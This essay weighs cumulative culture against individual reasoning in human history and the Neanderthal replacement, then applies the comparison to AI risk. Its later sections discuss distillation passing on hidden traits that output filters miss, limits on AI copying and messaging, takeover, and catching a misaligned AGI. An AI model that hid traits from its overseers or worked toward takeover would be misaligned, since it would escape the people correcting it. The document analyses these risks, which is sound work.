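In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that humans came to live almost everywhere on land because of cumulative culture, which is knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could have invented it. They accept that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and causal reasoning, but deny that this explains how humans spread so widely.

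Their best-known evidence comes from stranded explorers. In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed from Britain to find the Northwest Passage, with two ships, a hand-picked crew, a large library and three years' food. Ice trapped the ships off King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. Boyd writes in *Culture* that all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where Inuit had raised children for at least 700 years. The Netsilik, the Inuit of that area, have a name for the island's main harbour that means "lots of fat". They knew how to sew waterproof boots, burn seal fat in stone lamps and wait at a seal's breathing hole for the moment to strike. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen reached the same island in 1903 and learned these skills from the Netsilik, and his crew survived two winters there.

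The British sailors presumably had the same brains as the Netsilik, and they had about two years to work out how to survive. But the two groups differed in more than what they knew. Franklin's expedition had over a hundred men to feed in a habitat that supported only small groups, whereas Amundsen had a crew of six. Lead from their tinned food may also have weakened Franklin's men. Even an expert hunter might have failed to feed them all, although he would probably have saved some.

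The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better test because they already knew the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic seems to have killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings. The community lost its kayaks, bows and three-pronged fishing spears. The survivors were intelligent, remembered the tools and had a strong motive to recreate them, since char were plentiful in the streams, but for about 40 years nobody worked out how to make them. The population shrank. Around 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools, which the Polar Inuit adopted at once, and their numbers grew again.

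Sometimes reasoning would even do harm. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it safe by long soaking and toasting. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, which takes the example from Henrich, points out that any cyanide left in the root can do serious damage over the years, even in amounts too small to taste. A clever cook who tested each step by taste would therefore shorten the process and slowly poison her family.

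### Why copying alone doesn't help

It seems obvious that copying helps, since it saves everyone the trouble of rediscovering things. Boyd and his co-authors argue that this reasoning is wrong. Suppose that the right way to hunt is worth 10 units of food and that working it out costs 4, so a person who learns alone gains 6. The first imitators pay nothing and gain 10. Imitation therefore spreads, but as it does, more people copy someone who copied someone else, and the environment may have changed since anybody checked. The spread stops when copied behaviour is right only 60% of the time, because 0.6 × 10 is again 6. Everyone now averages 6, exactly as they did before anybody imitated. (The numbers are invented, but the result holds in much more realistic models.)

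Copying raises a population's average fitness only if it also helps the population produce new knowledge. This could happen if people work things out themselves when the evidence is clear and copy when it isn't. They can also copy a good design and improve it slightly, which is far easier than inventing one. Or they can copy whoever is most successful, without knowing why that person succeeds.

The history of the kayak keel in West Greenland shows how little insight a useful invention can take. Hunters there found that their kayaks veered off course while they aimed their guns. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer fixed a half-submerged board to his stern, in imitation of a ship's rudder. It was noisy and tended to break. Younger men made crude copies anyway and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden boards worked, and small changes over 50 years turned them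 into the modern keel. But Reimer did reason about the problem, and the younger men would have had nothing to copy if he hadn't.

### Children, apes and large brains

If humans are specialised for culture, children should differ from apes most in how they learn from others. Boyd and colleagues describe experiments in which an adult opens a puzzle box using some steps that plainly do nothing. Children copy every step, while chimpanzees mostly leave out the useless ones and get the reward more efficiently. The chimpanzees look cleverer in this task, but copying every step would preserve the manioc recipe.

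In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a large set of tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. Children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems involving space, quantity and causes. On social problems, which included learning a solution by watching, the children got roughly twice as many right. This is strong evidence that social learning comes early in human development. The results are still compatible with adults reasoning better than chimpanzees, since human brains are far from mature at two.

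Apes raised in human homes provide the opposite test to Franklin's. They were surrounded by human culture, and some learned to use household tools or signs, but none acquired anything like a human child's knowledge, so culture needs a brain that can take it in. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* reaches a similar conclusion from a model. In the model, social learning takes hold in populations with intermediate levels of knowledge, because members who know too little aren't worth copying and those who know a lot don't need to copy. The paper also cites earlier findings that cumulative culture appears only above certain thresholds of individual problem-solving. The brain's contribution need not be a uniquely human faculty. *The origins of human cumulative culture* notes that researchers have now found most of the proposed ones, such as teaching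 and shared goals, in other species to a lesser degree.

The timing suggests that culture explains most of what people have since achieved. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours. The great expansion out of Africa began only 50,000 to 60,000 years ago, long after *Homo sapiens* appeared. Brains have not grown in the 10,000 years since farming began. Brains could have been reorganised without growing, so this argument is weaker for the early expansion than for the last 10,000 years.

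### Replacing the Neanderthals

The encounter between Neanderthals and modern humans is the nearest thing to a test between two intelligent species. Neanderthals had lived in Europe for hundreds of thousands of years when modern humans arrived, roughly 45,000 years ago, and they were gone within several thousand years. In 2016 William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki published a model in which a cultural difference could have caused the extinction. According to the abstract, reprinted in *Model suggests Neanderthal extinction occurred due to human cultural superiority* (Yirka, 2016), a small modern population could drive out a larger Neanderthal one even if the two species were equally intelligent.

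The model adds culture to a standard description of competition. Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018), in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, give a simpler version, in which the number of Neanderthals, *N*₁, changes according to

d*N*₁/d*t* = *r*₁*N*₁ × [1 − (*N*₁ + *bN*₂)/*M*₁]

Here *N*₂ is the number of modern humans and *r*₁ is how fast Neanderthals multiply when food is plentiful. *M*₁ is their carrying capacity, the number their surroundings can support. The overlap, *b*, is how much of what Neanderthals need is used up by one modern human, relative to what one more Neanderthal would use. A matching equation describes the modern humans. The new assumption is that a species' carrying capacity jumps to a higher value once enough of its members have some useful skill, such as making small stone blades.

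Suppose that either species can number 1,000 without the skill and 2,000 with it, and that *b* is 0.6. If neither has the skill, they coexist at 625 each. If only the modern humans have it and they reach 2,000, they use the resources of 0.6 × 2,000 = 1,200 Neanderthals. That is more than the 1,000 Neanderthals their surroundings can support, so even a small number of Neanderthals would die out. If *b* were 0.4, about 240 Neanderthals would survive. Had the Neanderthals acquired the skill first, they would have had the advantage under the same equations.

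Individual ability enters the model through the share of people who have the skill. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a species needs 300 skilled members to reach the higher capacity. If people lose the skill three times as fast as they invent it, a quarter of them have it at any time, so the species needs a population of 1,200, and a population of 1,000 won't grow. If people forget a little less and a third of them have the skill, 900 is enough, and the population of 1,000 will grow to 2,000 unaided. A modest difference in how well individuals learn can produce a large difference in culture and numbers, so the two accounts are less opposed than their supporters suggest.

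The model shows that a cultural difference could have been enough, but not that one was, because it assumes that culture raises carrying capacity and that larger populations sustain more culture. Vaesen (2016) sets out the usual argument for the second assumption, which is that most learners copy an expert imperfectly, so a large group is more likely to include someone who equals or surpasses the expert. Among recent hunter-gatherers, however, larger populations don't have more kinds of tools. Wakano and colleagues reply that those populations may all be in the same one of the two states, which is possible but makes the theory harder to test. The simpler version also leaves out interbreeding, which did happen, and copying between the species. If Neanderthals could learn the skill from their neighbours, as Amundsen did, the advantage might have disappeared.

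### Replacement without an advantage

*A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) models the replacement without giving modern humans any advantage. (Feldman helped build both models.) In this model, Europe has a fixed number of places, each occupied by one band of hunter-gatherers. When a band dies out, a copy of another band, picked at random from either species, takes its place. Occasionally the replacement is instead a band of modern humans from Africa.

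Modern humans then eventually replace Neanderthals, because migration can restore the modern population in Europe if it dies out, but not the Neanderthal one. When Kolodny and Feldman let bands migrate both ways, the larger population usually won, and its odds of winning were roughly the square of the ratio of the two population sizes. If Africa had three times as many bands as Europe, the odds in favour of modern humans would be nearly nine to one.

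For chance to explain the replacement, it must have worked within the time the species overlapped, which Kolodny and Feldman took to be 12,000 years. With 5,000 people in Europe in bands of 50, chance is a plausible explanation if a territory changed hands at least about once every 500 years. They offer this as a null hypothesis, a baseline for testing other explanations, and take no position on whether modern humans were cleverer. But they point out that the two species' tools in the Levant were indistinguishable before the replacement, and that the burst of art and new tools in Europe may have resulted from the expansion rather than caused it.

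Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018), in *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, object that one-way migration amounts to a fitness advantage, because if modern bands could settle among Neanderthals but not the reverse, something must have made modern bands better at settling. Their model places 100 bands in a line, with modern bands on one side and Neanderthal bands on the other, and only the border moves. When the two sides were equal, bands had to last an average of four years for the replacement to fit into 10,000 years. When modern bands won 55% of the contests for a vacant place, bands could last 20 years. They add that modern humans also replaced other archaic humans in Africa and Asia, and that the chance of winning three even contests is one in eight.

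The point about migration is good, although Kolodny and Feldman's two-way version partly answers it. Africa's population might have been larger only because the continent is larger and warmer. The one-in-eight figure is weak, since a larger population would be favoured each time. The objection about speed depends heavily on how the model arranges territories. Kolodny and Feldman also tried a chain, but theirs arranged 100 bands in only ten links, and a typical territory changed hands 28 times. In the other team's line of 100, a typical territory changes hands about 2,500 times. The time replacement takes by chance grows with the square of the line's length, so a line ten times as long accounts for most of the difference. Neither arrangement looks much like Europe.

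Small advantages would also be hard to detect. Kolodny and Feldman estimate that the outcome would have depended mostly on chance if the selection coefficient was 0.0001, or perhaps as much as 0.01 where the competing groups were small.

Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient* that Neanderthals could have died out just because there were so few of them, even without rivals. (An Allee effect is a fall in breeding success when a population becomes sparse, for instance because mates are hard to find.) Newer evidence makes inbreeding look less likely, at least in Belgium and France. Day (2026) reports in *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* that DNA from 27 Neanderthals who lived there shortly before the extinction showed almost no mating between close relatives. The study of that DNA, *Genetic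 diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, found no significant build-up of harmful mutations compared with earlier Neanderthals. Bad luck and Allee effects remain possible explanations.

Climate doesn't seem to have been enough either. *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (the newsletter Anthropology & Primatology, 2026) describes a model of Ice Age Europe in which climate rarely drove the Neanderthals extinct unless the incoming modern human population grew large. *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction* (Popular Archaeology) reports a stronger conclusion from climate scientists in South Korea, that only competition explains why the Neanderthals disappeared so quickly. But one population can outcompete another for food without being cleverer.

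The Neanderthals' fate is therefore poor evidence that superior reasoning decides such contests. It still isn't reassuring, because a large-brained, long-established species disappeared, possibly because of numbers and migration alone. Sahlins and Osborne (2026) observe in *'News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties'* that theories of Neanderthal extinction have often mirrored the fears of the people proposing them, so anyone using the case to think about AI should also be wary of finding what they expect.

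### Competition among hominins

*Homo sapiens* has outlived many relatives besides Neanderthals. Van Holstein and Foley (2024), in *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins*, asked whether competition shaped the whole group of hominins, which includes humans and the extinct species closer to us than to chimpanzees. As a group fills its available niches, competition should make new species appear more slowly and existing ones die out faster. They used 385 fossil occurrences to estimate when each species began and ended, then compared those dates with the number of species alive at the time.

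Across all hominins, new species seemed to appear more slowly when there were already many. In our own genus, *Homo*, new species instead appeared faster when there were more species, with a probability of 68 to 84% depending on how the team allowed for gaps in the fossil record. Extinctions were more frequent when there were fewer species, with a probability above 99% in the two analyses that allowed for those gaps and 77% in the one that didn't. Van Holstein and Foley know of no other group in which extinction follows this pattern.

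They suggest that technology let *Homo* keep moving into new places and ways of life, where new species then formed, and that an innovative species sometimes replaced several others at about the same time. This would fit the cultural and cognitive accounts equally well, because the study measures neither tools nor thinking. The study also covers only seven or eight species of *Homo*. All but one died out, several close together near the end, and each extinction left fewer species alive when the next one happened. That could produce much of the link between extinctions and low diversity even without competition, and the team acknowledges that a cluster of extinctions caused by climate might do the same.

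### What each account implies for AI

If individual reasoning was decisive, a clever enough AI could be dangerous on its own with little outside help, and the relevant test is how well it solves problems that nobody has solved before. If accumulated knowledge was decisive, a less clever system could matter more, provided that many copies of it ran and pooled what they found. Limiting copying, messages between AIs and what they can read would then do more good than limiting how clever they are.

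On the cultural account, language models also start with an advantage gorillas lacked. Gorillas couldn't learn from human books, but developers train the models on an enormous amount of human writing, which puts them in Amundsen's position rather than Franklin's. People have the same books, though, so inheriting human knowledge would only bring an AI level with humanity as a whole. To pull ahead, it would need something more, such as speed, numbers or a better way of passing knowledge on. Some knowledge also isn't in books. The Polar Inuit could describe a kayak but not build one, and much of the knowledge that keeps a chip factory running is probably just as hard to learn from a description.

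AI systems already pass on skills far better than people do, because a duplicate of a trained model has the same skills from the start. But what one copy works out on the job doesn't automatically reach the others. Someone has to train it into the next version, or the copies have to leave notes that others read.

Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs, is the closest counterpart to learning from an expert. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek compared it with learning alone. One copy of a mid-sized model, trained by trial and error on reasoning problems, solved 47% of the questions from a hard mathematics competition. Another copy, trained on worked answers from DeepSeek's larger R1 model, solved 73%. R1 had itself improved largely by trial and error, so the second copy's result still depended on that kind of learning.

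Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody meant to teach, much as children copy the useless steps when they are shown how to open a puzzle box. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also developed a stronger preference for owls, although the numbers had no visible connection with birds. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same base model. A developer who filtered a teacher model's outputs for bad content might therefore miss a bad tendency that the outputs still pass on.

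AI models that copy without checking fail roughly as Boyd and colleagues' argument predicts. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each generation of models learns only from the previous one's output, rare facts disappear first and the text eventually degenerates. Fresh human data can prevent this, and so can any test that separates right answers from wrong ones. Such tests may be one reason AI has progressed so fast in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the work.

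AI differs most obviously from a lone genius in communication, since developers now run agents in teams that divide up a task and exchange results. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers scored 90% higher than a single agent on the company's internal research test. On a related test, though, most of the variation in performance came from how much text the agents processed. Such a team may gain mainly from doing more work at once, whereas cumulative culture would require later teams to build on what earlier ones discovered.

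People usually still decide which outputs go into the next model's training. If the cultural account is right, that decision is an unusually good place to intervene, but it becomes less useful as developers let models choose the training data and methods.

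## What the comparison does to an estimate of AI risk

Anyone who turns the animal record into a probability has to decide which newly arrived species resemble AI. Freitas-Groff's 2023 exercise is the clearest example of how much that decision matters, because he shows each step. He estimates the share of existing species that died out after a "relatively superintelligent" species arrived, and uses it as a prior (a starting probability to adjust as other evidence comes in) for AGI causing human extinction.

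### Which species count as intelligent

Freitas-Groff starts with megafauna, large animals such as mammoths and ground sloths. About half of these species went extinct in the millennia after humans reached them. If humans are the only fair precedent for AGI, the prior for extinction is about 50%.

But other great apes also use tools and have large frontal lobes. There are eight living species of great ape, including humans, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. The average for a great ape is therefore 50%/8, or 6.25%. Averaging over about 450 primate species gives 0.11%. He does the same with other counts of the victims:

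| What died out, or may do so | Humans only | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| Mammal species, projected over the next century | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

Dividing by eight assumes that a gorilla is as good a precedent for AGI as a human. Dividing by 450 extends that assumption to lemurs and marmosets. Freitas-Groff accepts that some primates are much less intelligent than others, but thinks that whales and other clever animals outside the group roughly make up for them. If intelligence gives power over other species only above a threshold that only humans have crossed, both divisions are mistakes.

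The seven zeros are also partly guesswork. Freitas-Groff infers them from how rarely any new species seems to wipe out another, and Richards and colleagues know of no nonhuman case in which the more intelligent species did so. But the first gorillas and orangutans appeared long ago, and there is no good record of which species lived beside them. Freitas-Groff also counts only living species, which leaves out Neanderthals and *Homo erectus*, arguably the best precedents after ourselves. Counting by genus raises the great-ape figure from 6.25% to 16.8%, mainly because there are only four great-ape genera to divide by.

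Freitas-Groff also counts invasive mammals because they bring new abilities. Using data on island birds, he estimates that each introduced mammal predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.58 percentage points. Introduced plant-eaters did not raise it. Both were new to the islands, so novelty alone doesn't explain the losses. The estimate is per predator, so an island that received ten would lose roughly 6% of its bird species.

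### A share of species is not a risk to one species

If half of the megafauna species died out, a species picked at random had a 50% chance of being one of them, but individual species may have faced very different risks. Half might have been almost certain to die out and the other half almost certain to survive, and the total would be the same.

Like the extinct megafauna, humans are large and slow to breed. But there are more than eight billion of us, on every continent, and we can live on many different foods. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a process able to destroy global institutions would still need another way to kill all the scattered survivors. Mammoths had no institutions to lose, so we can't use the megafauna record to estimate how difficult that extra step would be. But an agent that wanted to kill everyone could search for the survivors.

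The share also depends on which species one counts. A reply to Raemon (2025), in *How many species has humanity driven extinct?*, cites 927 extinctions since 1500 on the Red List, which sets a high bar for declaring a species extinct. That is less than 0.1% of the roughly two million species that biologists have described, but they have never checked whether most of those species still exist. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt writes in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* that 34% of all mammals disappeared between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. Freitas-Groff applies the same percentage only to large and medium-sized mammals, which is more plausible because most mammal species are small and few small ones died out.

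### Adjusting for speed

The megafauna took tens of thousands of years to disappear worldwide, so Freitas-Groff uses two methods to decide how much of that loss to expect within ten or fifty years of AGI.

In the first case, AGI moves no faster than a biological species. He then sets the human-based figures to zero for both periods. He doubts that the risk would be exactly zero, but thinks an AI might need a long time to persuade or kill large numbers of people.

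In the second method, the damage depends on how much computing the newcomer has done. Freitas-Groff estimates how many computations human brains had performed by the time of the megafaunal extinctions, then uses a forecast of computing power to estimate the chance that AI will match that total. He gets 24.7% within ten years and 100% within fifty. Giving the two methods equal weight lowers the original 50% to about 6% over ten years (0.5 × 24.7% × 50%) and 25% over fifty.

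The second method assumes that humans were held back by how fast they could think. Much of the delay was probably due to walking and breeding, so hunters who thought ten times as fast would not have populated the Americas ten times as soon. AI doesn't have to travel on foot, but building factories and robots also takes time. The computing total is therefore a poor guide to how quickly an AI could do harm, and an estimate based on it could be too high or too low.

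### Do the causes have to match?

One objection is that animals die out from causes that may have nothing to do with AGI. Freitas-Groff also replies that people who worry about AGI because of what humans did to animals already assume that such cases are informative even if the details differ. This answers someone who cites gorillas but won't consider other species, but not someone who thinks that none of these cases tells us much about AI.

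The causes seem to matter, as the difference between introduced predators and plant-eaters suggests. According to Steinhardt, most predators don't exterminate their prey because the prey evolve defences and the predators starve when prey become scarce. Humans escaped both limits because they reached animals that had never evolved alongside them, and could live on other foods while they hunted the last of a species. They also coordinated well and used tools.

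Steinhardt finds that AI shares several features with past causes of catastrophe, since it can copy itself, adapt quickly to new data and learn to coordinate. Comparing features is a better way to judge similarity than counting apes, because it starts from what made some newcomers destructive. But it doesn't give a probability of catastrophe.

### How the weights change the answer

A simple mixture shows how much depends on the judgement of similarity. Let *w* be the weight on the human case, and put the rest on introduced predators:

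estimate = *w* × 50% + (1 − *w*) × 0.58%

The estimate is about 25% if *w* is 0.5 and about 5.5% if *w* is 0.1. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and they treat a share of species as if it were the risk to one species. Nearly all of each estimate comes from the human case. With *w* at 0.1, for example, doubling the predators' figure would raise the estimate only to about 6%.

The estimate also depends on the kind of average used. The mixture above is an arithmetic mean, which a single high figure can dominate. Freitas-Groff also reports geometric means, which he calculates by multiplying odds and taking a root. The same two cases have odds of 1 to 1 and about 1 to 170, so with equal weights their geometric mean is about 1 to 13. That is a probability of about 7%, compared with 25% for the arithmetic mean. In his fifty-year figures for newly capable species, the arithmetic mean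 is 6.7% and the geometric mean is 0.5%.

He combines these with other reference classes, such as asteroids and past inventions, and gives the species figures the most weight. His priors for human extinction from AGI by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with means between about 0.03% and 4%. He leans slightly toward thinking the species figures are too low for AGI, because a very high absolute level of intelligence might let an AI improve itself. But people design AGI, which could make the figures too high.

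The mixture has a hidden assumption that any weight taken from the predators must go to the humans. Someone who decides that a rat's advantage is nothing like an AI's doesn't have to conclude that the risk is 50%. They could keep a weight of 0.1 on the human case and put the other 0.9 on direct arguments about AI, which would then mostly determine the estimate. If the risk based on those arguments is 1%, the total is 5.9%, and if it is 30%, the total is 32%.

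### What the lost megafauna suggest

An Effective Altruism Forum post by kpurens, *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, uses the same losses but doesn't calculate a probability. It argues that extinctions closely followed human arrival on continent after continent and were worst among large mammals, which competed with people directly or indirectly. Climate doesn't explain the extinctions in the Americas well, because animals there had survived many similar changes without major losses.

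This is good evidence that an intelligent newcomer can cause extinctions on a huge scale, but the post probably overstates how uniform the pattern was. Steinhardt follows a 2006 review by Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky, which attributes most losses in Australia and on islands to humans, most of those in Eurasia to climate, and those in North America to a combination of the two. He also thinks that hunting on the larger land masses took several thousand years to drive species extinct.

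The post's hopeful example is Africa, where large animals evolved alongside humans and far fewer species went extinct. If the same holds for AI, people could reduce the danger by adapting to it as it develops. But African animals had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt, starting when humans were much less skilled hunters. Some species that couldn't adapt may have died out before the period covered by the extinction count, which would make Africa look safer than it was.

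People can learn from weaker AIs. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), where P(doom) means a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster, treats recent incidents as useful warnings because AI companies and officials have started to respond to them. But it gives people only a 30% chance of identifying and stopping a misaligned AGI in time.

Adapting together doesn't guarantee safety either. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people help keep AIs aligned, but each AI gets less of that help as the number of AIs grows. If AIs can also outgrow the human population without human help, alignment disappears and humans eventually die out. The same can happen if everyone benefits from the work of keeping AIs aligned and people leave it to others. These results depend on the model's assumptions, and the paper gives no estimate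 of how likely those are to hold.

The forum post also mentions dogs, which have done well as partners of humans. Dogs are in no danger of extinction, but people decide where most of them live and whether they breed. A similar outcome for humans would not count as extinction in Freitas-Groff's exercise, but it could count as what he calls takeover, which is AI control of resources that people could otherwise use. His priors for takeover are much higher, between 5% and 60%. These are estimates of how much AI would control, and people might still control the AI.

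### Reference-class tennis

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander shows how easily two people can reach opposite base rates. One can put the risk from AI at about 0%, because there have been a hundred major inventions since farming began and none killed everyone. The other can put it at about 100%, because about a dozen human-like species gave rise to more intelligent successors, which wiped them out each time. Critics call this exchange "reference-class tennis", since each side can always respond with a new class that favours it.

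Both of Alexander's examples are weaker evidence than they seem. A clean record across a hundred inventions doesn't show that the next one carries no risk. Freitas-Groff applies a standard correction for this and estimates the risk at 0.6% to 6%, depending on which inventions count as threatening. The successor species are worse evidence, because some ancestors may have evolved into their successors, and researchers still disagree about whether intelligence had anything to do with the best-studied replacement, that of the Neanderthals.

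Freitas-Groff finds the complaint informative but not very damaging, since some reference classes are more plausible than others and the spread of results indicates a reasonable range. Comparing the classes also shows which one someone must rely on to reach a high or low number. In his case, concern about AI rises as more weight is given to what humans did to other animals. He also responds to the related worry that people use base rates to shut down discussion, saying that discussion should start with them.

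That is a fair defence of using reference classes to find out where people disagree, but a weaker defence of the resulting probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that an estimate of car-accident risk might vary by 20% with the choice of past data, which is good enough for an insurer. Freitas-Groff's megafauna figure varies 450-fold. Narayanan and Kapoor reject animal extinctions as a reference class for AI because they provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The objection about building it fails, since a prior for what happens after AGI arrives doesn't have to predict its arrival. The objection about losing control is harder to answer, because the extinct animals never controlled humans in the first place.

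### Estimates from 2026

Prominent recent estimates rest mostly on judgement rather than counts of species. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%, and that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes extinction at 10 to 20%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates from 241 language models, with a median of 10% and the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence because the models were trained on much of the same human writing, including other people's estimates.

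Forecasters' estimates of AI risk depend heavily on how bad the outcome has to be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 70%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, the median superforecaster gave 0.88%.

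*My P(doom) is 17.42%* uses that last figure in a mixture much like the one above. It gets 17.42% by giving 60% of the weight to the superforecasters' 0.88% and 40% to its own estimate of 42.22%, which is built up from separate claims about AI. The essay calls the weights largely arbitrary. A year earlier, its author had given the superforecasters 80% of the weight, which would lower the result to about 9%.
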